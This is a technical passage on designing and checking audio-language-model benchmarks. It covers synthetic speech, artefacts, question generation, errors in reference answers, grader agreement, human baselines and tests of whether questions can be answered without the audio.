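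Composing a scene doesn't make every label certain. In MixCards, the timings and loudness are measured, but Qwen3-Omni wrote many of the descriptive labels, and it also scored highest of the six models in the validation test. When people corrected a sample of 565 descriptions, no model's score changed by more than two points and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that labelling errors did not determine the ranking. A stronger test would use descriptions that people wrote from scratch, because someone correcting a model's text may keep much of its wording.

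### The same questions in human and synthetic speech

The cleanest test of synthetic speech keeps the questions the same and changes only the voice. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to users' mistaken claims, includes a small test that compares recordings of three people, each reading 100 school mathematics problems, with a synthetic version. GPT-4o-mini-audio scored 95.0% on the synthetic speech and an average of 95.7% on the human speech. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% and 49%, respectively. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The human speakers were also reading from text, so neither version had the hesitations and corrections of ordinary conversation.

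Gosai and colleagues ran a larger comparison on spontaneous speech. They transcribed their contributors' recordings with Whisper and converted the transcripts back to speech with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. They excluded conversations that contained interruptions or depended on background sounds or tone of voice, leaving 385. A model passes a conversation if its final reply meets every criterion in the rubric. These are the pass rates when the models replied in text.

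| Model | Human speech | Synthetic speech | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6% | 56.6% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 49.1% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 41.6% | 42.9% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 27.3% | 28.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 27.8% | +1.8 |
| GPT Realtime | 24.2% | 29.4% | +5.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | 15.8% | 17.9% | +2.1 |

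All seven models did better on synthetic speech, by an average of 2 points. This suggests a small real effect, but most of the individual gains could be chance. If a fifth of a model's results changed between the two versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, and only GPT Realtime's gain would exceed it. The top three models kept their order. GPT Realtime rose from sixth to fourth, overtaking two models that had been within about 3 points of it.

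Three of the models could also reply in speech, and when they did, all three performed slightly worse on synthetic input. The declines were three, two and one conversations out of 385, too few to need an explanation, though Gosai and colleagues suggest that training may have adapted the models to human voices.

Synthetic speech helped most on conversations in which people corrected or revised what they had said, where the average pass rate for text replies rose from 30.2% to 33.7%. Part of this gain may come from the transcription step, since Whisper can drop hesitations and tidy up unclear words. The selection of human recordings could also exaggerate the gap, because contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed.

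Synthetic speech therefore seems adequate for questions that depend only on the words, such as spoken exam questions. It is riskier when close rankings matter or when the benchmark is meant to test how models handle untidy speech. Neither comparison supports using it for questions about emotion or tone of voice, because one used mathematics problems and the other left such questions out.

### Artefacts that help or mislead models

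Generated speech is often cleaner than recorded speech, which can make a test too easy. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran six speech recognisers on both versions. With a standard voice from the XTTS generator, the word error rate was 5.7 points lower on average than on the real recordings. When they also copied each recording's background noise, frequency balance and compression, the gap shrank to 1.8 points.

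Adding noise to every synthetic clip can widen the gap in error rates between synthetic and real speech. Chatterbox's standard voice already gave error rates close to those for real speech, and adding noise increased the average mismatch from 2.7 to 5.1 points. Designers should measure whether their synthetic speech is too easy or too hard before adjusting it.

The distortion is larger when the same speech generator produces both training and test data. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a recogniser trained on synthetic children's speech had a word error rate of 2.1% on matching synthetic speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. A recogniser trained on real speech from the same collection had error rates of 4.4% on the synthetic speech and 8.8% on the real speech. The synthetic test was easier for both, but much more so for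 the recogniser trained on synthetic speech.

Audio-language models may have a similar advantage if their training data includes speech from the same generator that the benchmark uses. This could explain GPT Realtime's large gain in the test by Gosai and colleagues, since OpenAI made both the model and the voice. But GPT-4o Audio, also from OpenAI, had the smallest gain of the seven models. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to check this, so a sensible precaution is to generate the test speech with two or more unrelated systems and compare the scores.

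Listeners can also notice when speech is synthetic. *The State Of TTS* (2025) measured how often people mistook generated speech for a human recording, and no open-source system came close to the rate for real recordings. One generator that seemed to match human quality in side-by-side ratings passed as human only 61% of the time. Newer systems may do better. But if a question asks whether a speaker sounds annoyed, designers should check that listeners hear annoyance in the generated voice, and not rely on the emotion they requested.

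Edits can leave traces, such as a click at a join or a background hum that suddenly stops. A model could learn to detect these without recognising the sound, so Sridhar and colleagues added padding and fades around inserted effects. There is little sign so far that models use such traces. On LongAudioSpan's questions about the number and position of edits, five closed models averaged 43.8% for modified passages, 38.7% for added sounds and 32.8% for deleted passages, compared with 25% for guessing. These scores should be much higher if the traces were revealing the answers. Models could begin to use the traces if developers train them on edited audio.

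Implausible combinations are harder to remove. A composed scene may have a rooster in an office, or a background sound as loud as the person speaking. A model that relies on which sounds usually occur together would do worse on such scenes than on real recordings, and one that ignores context would do better. Copying the timing, loudness and co-occurrence of sounds in real scenes, as in MixCards, reduces this problem.

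### Checking synthetic items against natural ones

Iyer and colleagues checked SCENEBench by collecting 20 natural clips for each of the three tasks that used synthetic audio. The vocal-sound task already used real recordings. The table gives the multiple-choice scores for background sounds and the scores for movement when the prompt asked about it directly.

| Model | Background, synthetic | Background, natural | Movement, synthetic | Movement, natural |
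|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2% | 80% | 20.2% | 5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 60.2% | 90% | 57.2% | 15% |
| Gemini | 30.8% | 80% | 32.2% | 20% |
| DeSTA2 | 24.9% | 40% | 22.4% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 70% | 49.0% | 20% |
| Average | 39.6% | 72% | 36.2% | 15% |

With 20 clips, these natural scores are very imprecise. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%. A check of this size can reveal a gap of 30 or 40 points, but it would usually miss a 10-point gap.

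Several of the gaps are large enough to detect. GPT-4o scored 70% on the natural background sounds but only 8% on the synthetic ones, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its synthetic score is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognise background sounds in real recordings. Iyer and colleagues point out that the natural sounds were easier to hear because they often occurred between stretches of speech instead of underneath them.

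Iyer and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models largely carries over to natural audio. This holds fairly well for mixed-language speech, where the same three models led on both the synthetic and natural versions. It is much less clear for the other tasks. Qwen2-Audio ranked first on synthetic movement but tied for third on natural movement, where the gap between the lowest score (5%) and the highest (20%) was three clips.

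The natural clips also differ from the synthetic ones in more than realism. Iyer and colleagues took the movement clips from ESC-50 and from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and chose them because their loudness rose, fell or fluctuated, but a person reading aloud can get louder without moving closer. In the mixed-language task, the synthetic items are mostly in English and the natural ones are mostly in another language. Any of these differences could explain a gap in scores between natural and synthetic clips.

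A better check is to test models with the same question on a natural and a synthetic version of the same clip. For speech, designers can have people read the synthetic items aloud, or synthesise some of the recorded ones. For scenes, they can rebuild real recordings, as Sridhar and colleagues did. Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If a model scores about 70% on both versions of 200 items and its result differs between versions on 30 of them, the margin on the difference is about 5.4 points, compared with 9 points for two unrelated sets of 200. If pairing is impossible, the natural sample needs roughly 100 items for a margin of 10 points, about the same as a benchmark category.

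The check should also match the claim that designers want to make. Tuncer and colleagues set separate requirements for four properties before seeing their results:

- **Ranking:** Synthetic and real speech should put the recognisers in nearly the same order, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.80, and preserve at least 90% of the significant differences between pairs.
- **Error level:** For at least 80% of recognisers, the error rates on the two versions should be within 2 points of each other.
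- **Difficulty of each sentence:** The same sentences should be hard in both versions, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60, and no more than 20% of results should show an error on the synthetic version alone.
- **Calibration:** A formula fitted on the other recognisers should predict a recogniser's real error rate from its synthetic one to within 3 points on average.

A test set can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Speech generated with VoxCPM2 to imitate the original speakers agreed best with the real recordings on which sentences were hard, with a correlation of 0.62. But it was so easy to recognise that its error rate was 10.2 points too low. That would be a serious fault if the benchmark reports how often models fail, and a less serious one if it only compares models.

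Tuncer and colleagues also express the quality of a synthetic test set as the number of real recordings it is worth. If $W$ is a recogniser's error rate on all the real recordings, $W(S)$ its error rate on the synthetic set and $\hat{W}(n)$ its error rate on $n$ randomly chosen real recordings, the worth is the $n$ for which

$$E\,|\hat{W}(n) - W| = |W(S) - W|$$

averaged over recognisers. In other words, it is the size of the random sample of real recordings that would be off by the same amount on average. The standard XTTS voice was worth 9 recordings. The best version, which imitated each speaker with Chatterbox and copied the recording conditions, was worth 122, with a 95% interval of 49 to 239, or 70 when they used 19 recognisers. These figures are for Turkish speech recognition and may not carry over to questions about audio, but the method would work with accuracy in place of word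 error rate. They also show that generating thousands more clips can't correct a consistent bias, whereas a hundred well-chosen recordings may reveal it.

The check should include some models that are close in ability, and only a few points apart if the benchmark is meant to rank leading models. In the Chatterbox tests on the main set of recordings, speech from every version put the six recognisers in the right order, even when the error rates were several points off. That test was easy because the six ranged from the smallest version of Whisper to one of the largest. On a second corpus, speech from the standard Chatterbox voice put two of the 15 pairs of recognisers in the wrong order.

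## Writing the questions and checking the reference answers

After collecting recordings, designers need questions and reference answers that other listeners would accept. Experts wrote and checked the MMAU-Pro questions by hand, while models generated the LongAudioSpan questions from captions (written descriptions of the audio) and people reviewed the results.

### Expert writing and automatic generation

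| Step | MMAU-Pro | LongAudioSpan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to ask | An expert listens to the whole recording | Models caption the recording, and a language model picks a topic from the caption |
| Writing the question and options | The same expert | The language model, which also cites the caption entries it used |
| Checking the facts | Another expert | An audio model compares each cited entry with the recording |
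| Final review | Experts check cultural sensitivity and explanations | A person plays the relevant passage, then accepts, corrects or rejects the item |

Over 25 people worked on MMAU-Pro, and Kumar and colleagues divided the tasks by expertise. Writers had to skip videos that make sense only with the picture, and they could not describe the audio in the question. For each question, they decided whether to offer answer options, partly based on how easily someone could rule out the wrong ones from the wording alone. Language models were used only for grammar and style.

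Questions written by experts can still contain factual mistakes. One sample question asks which insect family has a single representative in the recording, but the options (Blattodea, Odonata, Lepidoptera and Diptera) are orders, not families. A single checker can also miss an ambiguous question. If one in five competent listeners would reject the reference answer, there is a 20% chance that one checker will object and a 67% chance that at least one of five will.

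*HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check for its 320 music questions. Three music theory experts each answered the others' questions without knowing the intended answers, and revised their own questions until nobody disagreed. The usual faults were questions that depended on personal interpretation, wrong options that were easy to rule out, and imprecise labels. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether their checkers saw the proposed answer first, or how often they disagreed with it.

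For LongAudioSpan, Huang and colleagues began with a timestamped transcript, which a language model split into segments of up to about five minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then described the speakers, their tone of voice, the surroundings and any other sounds in each segment's audio. A language model added links between segments, such as causes and contrasts. The finished caption is a list of short entries, most with a time range. When a model writes a question, it cites the entries it used, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash checks them against the audio and rejects the question if any entry fails.

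In one production run, 88% of candidate questions passed this check, but only about 8% remained after a filter removed those that a model could answer without listening. At that rate, the 1,080 ordinary multiple-choice questions would have required about 13,500 candidates, far more than a small team could write by hand. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the surviving questions the human reviewers rejected, which would be the best measure of how well the automatic steps worked.

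Such steps can miss faulty items. In an audit of three Korean benchmarks built by AI agents, people judged over 90% of 360 released items answerable, according to *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026). For KMMAU, whose questions the agents wrote directly from Korean audio, the figure was 92.4%, so roughly one item in 13 was suspect. The faults included ambiguous wrong options and questions that the audio did not answer.

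### What a caption leaves out

A model that writes questions from a caption can ask only about what the caption mentions. If a refrigerator hums during an interview but the caption describes a quiet studio, the model won't ask about the hum, and it may write a question whose reference answer is "a quiet studio". A reviewer who plays the passage can correct that answer, but correcting it doesn't add the missing question about the hum. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it is most severe for the longest recordings, where omissions are hardest to catch.

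Counting questions are especially vulnerable to events missing from the caption. If a phone rings four times in an hour-long recording and the caption lists three rings, a reviewer who plays only those three moments will find each one correct. The reviewer would have to listen to the whole hour to notice the fourth.

The process may also favour sounds that models already detect well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has to detect a sound and Qwen3-Omni-Flash has to confirm it. Only 69% of perception questions passed the check against the audio, compared with 90% for understanding and 88% for reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute the perception failures to captions that describe events absent from the audio. But some of the rejected sounds could have been real and too faint for the checking model to detect, and rejecting them would have removed some of the benchmark's hardest listening questions.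 People could listen to a sample of the rejected items to measure how often this happens.

In one of the main results, GPT-5.4 scored higher on the ordinary multiple-choice questions from the captions than any audio model did from the recordings. Part of this lead comes from the test's design, because the questions were written from those captions and the filter kept a question only if a text model could answer it from the caption. This weakens the result as evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty is extracting information from the audio.

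### When language models reword questions

Designers may ask a language model to tidy the wording of questions that people wrote. To test the effect, Kumar and colleagues kept the audio the same and had Qwen3-235B reword every MMAU-Pro question, then had GPT-4o produce a different rewording.

| Model | Original wording | Qwen3 rewording | GPT-4o rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-MM | 37.5% | 40.2% | 41.3% |
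| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.4% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

They conclude that the rewording introduced familiar language patterns that steer models towards the right answer regardless of the audio. A simpler explanation is that the new questions were easier to understand. The prompts specified "clear and concise" wording and mentioned only the question, not its options or answer, so it is hard to see how the rewriting model would have favoured the correct option.

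Running the reworded questions without audio would help to show whether scores rose because the new wording is clearer or because it gives away answers. If scores rose by as much as they did with audio, the wording would be giving away answers, but clarity would be the better explanation if they rose only with audio. Kumar and colleagues don't report this test.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the main results, the same models scored 38.7% and 46.1% on the original questions, higher than their starting scores in the rewording test. Measured from the main results, the gains shrink from 3.8 and 5.2 points to 2.6 and 2.5. The version that Kumar and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 omits the rewording test.

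Other benchmarks do not show the same gain. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) tested four open models on the original questions and six model-written rewordings of MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and MMSU. It averaged each model's scores on each benchmark over all seven versions. Of the 12 averages, 11 were lower than the score on the original wording, by up to 2.8 points, and the other was 0.3 points higher. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 73.3% to 73.1% and Kimi-Audio from 71.1% to 68.9%. In *HalluAudio* (2026), a test of whether models report sounds that are not there, rewording 1,000 template-written questions lowered the average of five models from 47.9% to 47.2%.

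So having a language model reword questions doesn't reliably make them easier. MMAU-Pro may have gained more because its questions came from many writers and needed more editing, but nobody has tested this.

Rewording the options is riskier. When López and colleagues reworded only the correct option, 11 of the 12 average scores rose, and Audio Flamingo 2 went from 45.3% to 63.2% on MMAR. The new options were usually longer, and the models tended to choose the longest one. Designers who use a model to edit options should therefore have it edit all of them together, and should compare scores with and without audio, both before and after the edits.

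### Errors in MMAU and MMAR

In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) checked two benchmarks already in use, the 1,000 questions of MMAU's test-mini and the 1,000 of MMAR. They were collecting human grades to train a model to score open-ended answers, so they removed the multiple-choice options and had 15 audio-language models answer in their own words.

The graders were the authors and 37 volunteers at a summer workshop on speech and language technology, including professors, researchers and graduate students. Each grader saw a question, the reference answer, one model's answer and a short explanation by Gemini 2.5 Flash of why the reference answer fits the audio. They graded the model's answer from 1 to 5, could play the recording if the text wasn't enough, and could flag faults in the item. They graded 3,580 of the 30,000 answers, and each graded answer received an average of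 2.7 grades.

The authors then spent two weeks reviewing every flagged item and 128 questions that had received no grades or flags. AI tools helped draft corrections, and people approved them.

| Corrected part | MMAU | MMAR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | 268 | 134 | 402 (20.1%) |
| Reference answer | 30 | 43 | 73 (3.6%) |
| Rationale | 166 | 150 | 316 (15.8%) |

Many of the 402 question corrections probably fixed problems caused by the change from multiple-choice format, so they don't show that a fifth of the original questions were badly written. The flag for a faulty question included cases where the wording refers to options that the grader couldn't see. For example, "Which of these sounds comes first?" is a sound multiple-choice question but makes no sense without its options. The rationales were not part of the original benchmarks.

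The 73 corrected reference answers are more worrying, because a wrong reference answer penalises models that are right. On MMAR, 4.3% of reference answers needed correction, so if a model scores 85%, errors in the answer key could account for more than a quarter of its apparent mistakes. That is an upper limit, because some corrections were to incomplete answers, which may still be the best of four options.

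The true error rate could be higher than 3.6%. Graders mostly worked from text and were told to rely on the reference answer and rationale instead of their own interpretation of the audio. Gemini had also seen the reference answer before writing the rationale, which could have led it to justify a wrong one. However, many flags turned out to be mistaken. Graders flagged 309 reference answers, about four times as many as the authors corrected.

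*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, has a similar limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but got wrong. Checking such questions is an efficient way to find errors, but it leaves the overall error rate unknown. Measuring that rate requires checking a random sample of items, and for an audio benchmark, people have to listen to every clip in the sample.

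Sedláček and colleagues also had people grade answers to 384 MMAU-Pro questions, chosen to match the benchmark's mix of categories. Graders flagged 19 reference answers, but the researchers made no corrections, so these are suspected errors. The paper gives the share as 2.3%, but 19 out of 384 is 4.9%.

### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Sedláček and colleagues measured how consistently people graded the same answer with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among graders with the disagreement expected by chance:

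$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades given to the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between grades paired at random from the whole set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha can be used when the number of graders varies between answers, so it suits data like these.

Suppose two people grade three answers, giving the first 1 and 1, the second 3 and 4, and the third 5 and 5. If we measure disagreement as the squared difference between grades, $D_o$ is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33. The average over all 15 possible pairs of the six grades is 6.73, so alpha is 1 − 0.33 / 6.73, or 0.95. If the second answer had received 1 and 5 instead, alpha would be 0.44. Sedláček and colleagues used a version for ordered scales, which also counts distant grades as a bigger disagreement than neighbouring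 ones.

Alpha was 0.76 over all the grades for MMAU and MMAR. After their review, Sedláček and colleagues discarded the grades for 545 questions, or 32% of all grades. Alpha was 0.59 among the discarded grades and 0.82 among the rest, so discarding them reduced disagreement from 24% to 18% of the level expected by chance.

This supports their view that faulty items caused much of the disagreement. But some increase in agreement was likely anyway, because one reason to flag an item was that the grader found it ambiguous. Correcting the items and having new people grade the same answers would have been a stronger test. The 0.82 is also weak evidence that the reference answers are right, because graders can agree perfectly that an answer matches a wrong reference.

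Chance-corrected measures of agreement can also be low when nearly all items belong to one category, even if reviewers usually agree. In the Korean audit, reviewers usually agreed that an item was answerable, but Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was only 0.147. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* treats this as a statistical artefact. That is a fair defence of the overall agreement, but the low value still warns that reviewers may not agree on which items are faulty. If two reviewers each reject five items out of 100 and have no rejections in common, they agree on 90 items but do not agree that any particular item is faulty.

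### Wrong answers and real disagreement

When a model's answer conflicts with the reference, the reference may be wrong, or the question may have no single answer that competent listeners would accept. If a recording contains four knocks and the reference answer is three, the designer can confirm the error by listening again, and should then correct the answer and rescore the models.

An MMAR question that asks what a rabbit stepped on may have a fault of this kind. The reference answer is "Concrete ground". According to Gemini's rationale, a character says "And that's not wet cement" just before a thud, so the rabbit must have stepped on hard, dry cement. The line matches a scene in the film *Zootopia* in which a fox says it sarcastically to a rabbit standing in wet cement. If the clip comes from that scene, the reference answer is misleading and the rationale is wrong. Sedláček and colleagues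 kept the item and printed it as an example of disagreement among graders.

Another MMAR question, which is harder to settle, asks whether a barber understands English. The reference answer is no, but the evidence is indirect. A customer doubts that the barber understands, and someone in the shop later speaks another language. One model answered yes, citing the barber's responses to instructions. Three graders gave this answer 1 and two gave it 5. The high grades could be mistakes, but the recording may also support either answer, so changing the reference answer to "yes" would not solve the problem. The designer could ask what makes the customer doubt the barber, accept more than one answer, or drop the question.

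Graders who agree about the sound can also disagree about whether an answer's wording matches the reference. For an MMAU-Pro question with the reference answer "Scale", three graders scored the answer "Ruler" 1, 3 and 5, although both words can name the same object. A list of accepted synonyms would fix this.

Designers can find out which problem an item has by asking several people to answer it before they see the reference answer. If the listeners agree on a different answer, the reference is probably wrong, and if they are split, the question is probably ambiguous. The listeners need the right expertise. One MMAU-Pro question, for example, depends on the difference between a rumba clave and a son clave, two similar Latin rhythms that most people can't tell apart.

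Removing every contested question would remove much of what makes audio interesting, such as humour, sarcasm and mood. Even after Sedláček and colleagues discarded faulty items, 2.9% to 5.0% of answers in each benchmark had sharply conflicting grades. Designers can keep such questions and report their results separately, or give partial credit according to how many listeners chose each answer.

### Human baselines

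A human baseline is the score people get when they answer all or some of the same questions and are graded against the same reference answers. It depends on who takes part, how long they have, whether they can replay the clip or look things up, and how the researchers combine the listeners' answers.

A human baseline can differ greatly depending on whether researchers report the listeners' average score or the score of their majority answer. Suppose five people each answer 78% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 78%, but a majority of them would be right on about 93% of questions. The gain would be smaller with real listeners, who tend to make some of the same mistakes, but a baseline is still hard to interpret unless the researchers say which figure they used.

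Reports often leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and the test conditions. For audio, it would make sense to add the playback equipment and the number of replays.

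The human baseline on MMAU-Pro is 77.9%. Kumar and colleagues don't report who took the test, how many people took it, or which questions they answered. The score is well above both chance and the 59.2% scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model they tested, which suggests that people can answer most of the questions and that the models had considerable room to improve.

The human score of 77.9% depends on knowledge as well as hearing. Some questions require listeners to name an Indian raga or an order of insects, so a person may hear everything and still not know the answer. A model with more of this knowledge could score above 77.9% even if it perceives the audio less accurately than people do. Wrong reference answers also lower the human score, though probably not by much. If all 19 suspected errors in the sample of 384 were real, they would explain about 5 of the 22 points that people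 lost.

The figures for individual categories may also contain errors. On the voice questions, which test tone of voice, general knowledge and spoken science problems, the human score is 68.4% in the preprint and 78.4% in the published paper. A ten-point change on 290 questions should move the overall average by about half a point, but both versions give 77.9%, so one of the two voice scores is presumably a typing error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.7% on these questions, so whether it beat the human score depends on which version is correct.

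## Testing whether the questions can be answered without listening

MMAU includes a question about the source of "the moo sound", which people can correctly answer with "a cow" without listening. A benchmark's text prior is the extent to which people or models can answer its questions from the wording, the options and general knowledge alone. When the text prior is strong, part of the score doesn't reflect hearing. Designers can measure the text prior before release by removing the audio and seeing how far scores fall.

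### What to run

The easiest check is to give a text-only model the questions and options and compare its accuracy with chance. Designers can then run audio-language models on the same questions with the clip removed, silenced, replaced by noise or cut into fragments. The prompt, the order of the options and the method of extracting answers should match the normal run, so that only the audio differs.

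| Run | What it isolates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | What the wording and general knowledge give away | Refusals to guess; a weak model misses cues that a stronger one would find |
| Audio-language model, no audio | What this particular model can score without the clip | Some models handle text-only input badly |
| Audio-language model, silence | The same, with the input in its usual form | A model may treat the silence as evidence |
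| Audio-language model, noise | The same, with a signal for the encoder to process | Noise may resemble a real sound, such as rain |
| Audio-language model, one fragment at a time | Whether the evidence is in one part of the clip | Several fragments give the model several chances to guess |

Refusals can hide a model's ability to answer questions from the text alone. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave text-only models the questions from MuChoMusic. With the standard prompt, the models often declined to answer because they couldn't hear the music, so the researchers told them to guess anyway. Refusals would otherwise have counted as wrong answers.

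The score without audio also depends on which text-only model is tested. On MMAU, where guessing scores about 26%, López and colleagues measured 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.3% for Gemma 3 27B. Testing only Qwen would have made the problem look much smaller. Gemma's score is well above the 33.7% published for SALMONN-13B, which receives the audio.

Testing an audio-language model without audio isn't always possible. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about short piano passages, gives no text-only score for Audio Flamingo 3 or Music Flamingo because the two models followed instructions inconsistently when given only text.

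Silence and noise avoid this problem, but a model can treat either as the recording. If asked how many people are speaking, it may correctly answer that nobody is. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the audio out, citing earlier evidence that silence can change a model's output whatever the task.

### How much of the score remains

Foo and colleagues tested eight open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, counting two versions of Qwen3-Omni separately. They ran each model with and without audio, and also tested the text-only model it was built from. They summarise the results as a text-prior rate, which is accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with it:

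$$R = \frac{A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

| Benchmark | Original text-only models | Audio models, no audio | Audio models, with audio | Text-prior rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (test-mini) | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 65.1% |
| MMAR | 30.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple-choice) | 29.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 72.1% |

The text-prior rates of 60% to 72% include lucky guesses, so they can overstate how much of the models' performance comes from text alone. Suppose a model scores 50% on four-option questions whose wording gives no clue to the answer. Without the audio it guesses and scores 25%, half its score with audio, so its text-prior rate is 50% even though the true text prior is zero. The rate also rises as questions get harder, because accuracy with audio falls towards chance while accuracy without it stays the same.

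Subtracting the chance level $g$ from both scores removes this effect:

$$R' = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - g}{A_{\text{full}} - g}$$

Subtracting chance from both scores gives the share of a model's above-chance performance that remains without the clip. With the chance levels that Foo and colleagues use (25% for MMAU and MMAR, 25.9% for MMAU-Pro), the averages fall to 45% for MMAU, 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro. MMAU-Pro no longer has the highest figure, which suggests that its uncorrected 72.1% was high in large part because its questions are difficult. The correction matters most for weak models. DeSTA2.5 scored 26.1% on MMAR without audio and 46.4% with it, so the correction lowers its rate from 56% to 5%.

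MMAR's corrected figure should probably be even lower, because some of its questions have only two or three options. Using the benchmark's own chance level of 29.3%, the average drops from 29% to 18%. López and colleagues give a chance level of 33.0%, which would reduce the average to 5%, but their figure seems to come from simulated guesses. They also list 23.7% for random choice on MMAU's music questions, where the expected score must be at least 25% because no question has more than four options.

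Text priors inflate scores on all three benchmarks, but by less than the uncorrected rates suggest. The effect varies widely between models. Audio Flamingo 3 kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MMAU without audio, while DeSTA2.5 kept 8%.

Part of a model's ability to answer without audio comes from audio training. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio, compared with 45.5% for the text-only model it was built from. Training on many audio questions may teach a model which answers such questions usually have. It may also just make the model more willing to guess, or the training data may have included the test questions. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

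### Whether part of the clip is enough

Foo and colleagues also tested how much of each clip the models needed. They cut clips into two, three, four or five equal fragments and asked the question again with each fragment. Among the items that a model had answered correctly with the full clip but incorrectly without audio, they classed an item as solvable from a fragment if at least one fragment led to the right answer. No fragment led to the right answer for only 4.2% of these items on MMAU, 3.0% on MMAR and 4.0% on MMAU-Pro, and they conclude that very few questions need the whole clip.

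The problem is that each extra fragment is another chance to guess. With four options and $N$ fragments, a model that guesses at random gets at least one answer right with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^N$$

This is 44% for two fragments and 76% for five. It would be 98% if an item counted as solved when a model answered correctly from any of the 14 fragments produced by all four ways of cutting the clip. Foo and colleagues don't say which fragments they used for the classification. Either way, a benchmark whose questions all required the whole clip could still appear mostly solvable from fragments.

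Real models don't guess independently each time and may give the same wrong answer to every fragment, especially on these items, which they got wrong without audio. The true inflation could therefore be smaller than the formula gives, but 3.0–4.2% is still likely to be an underestimate.

Average accuracy on fragments is more informative, because extra attempts do not raise it. The table compares accuracy on full clips with accuracy on half clips, averaged over both halves and all eight models. The last column shows what share of the improvement from audio remains when models hear only half of each clip.

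| Questions | Full clip | Half clip | No audio | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 65% |
| MMAR speech | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% | 66% |
| MMAU-Pro speech | 57.6% | 49.6% | 33.0% | 67% |
| MMAU sound | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 82% |
| MMAU music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 93% |

The last column can be interpreted by assuming that a model scores at its no-audio accuracy when it hears a half without the evidence. A question then keeps all of the improvement if its evidence occurs in both halves, 50% on average if the evidence is in only one, and none if it requires both halves together. Many mixtures of these question types would produce the 65% for MMAU speech, so the share of the improvement that depends on hearing both halves could be anywhere from zero to 35%. For music, it is at most 7%.

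The half-clip scores therefore support the conclusion for music, but they are consistent with far more than 3–4% of speech questions requiring the whole clip. Researchers could settle this by repeating the fragment test with the same number of fragments from unrelated recordings. Any items "solved" that way would show how much of the original result was luck.

A question that can be answered from part of a clip isn't necessarily flawed. MMAU's clips last about ten seconds, and five seconds should be enough to tell which instrument is playing. Testing whether part of a clip is enough matters more for benchmarks meant to measure how well models connect distant parts of a recording.

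### MMAU-Pro's resistance to text shortcuts

Kumar and colleagues claim that MMAU-Pro's questions contain "minimal exploitable language cues". As evidence, they report that five text-only models scored between 16% and 33% on the benchmark, and that all four audio-language models they tested did worse when Gaussian noise replaced the recordings. The table adds the no-audio scores from Foo and colleagues, which cover only the multiple-choice questions.

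| Model | Real audio (Kumar and colleagues) | Noise (Kumar and colleagues) | Real audio (Foo and colleagues) | No audio (Foo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 57.7% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 38.7% | 34.9% | 43.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | – | – |

The fall in scores shows that these models use the audio on some questions, but it doesn't show that the other questions lack cues. Audio Flamingo 3 lost only 4.5 points when given noise. It kept 84% of its margin above chance (23.4%), while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 25%. All the models answered the same questions, so the low scores on noise may only mean that some models are worse at using the cues. Audio Flamingo 3's score on noise is therefore the better guide to how well a model can do from the text alone.

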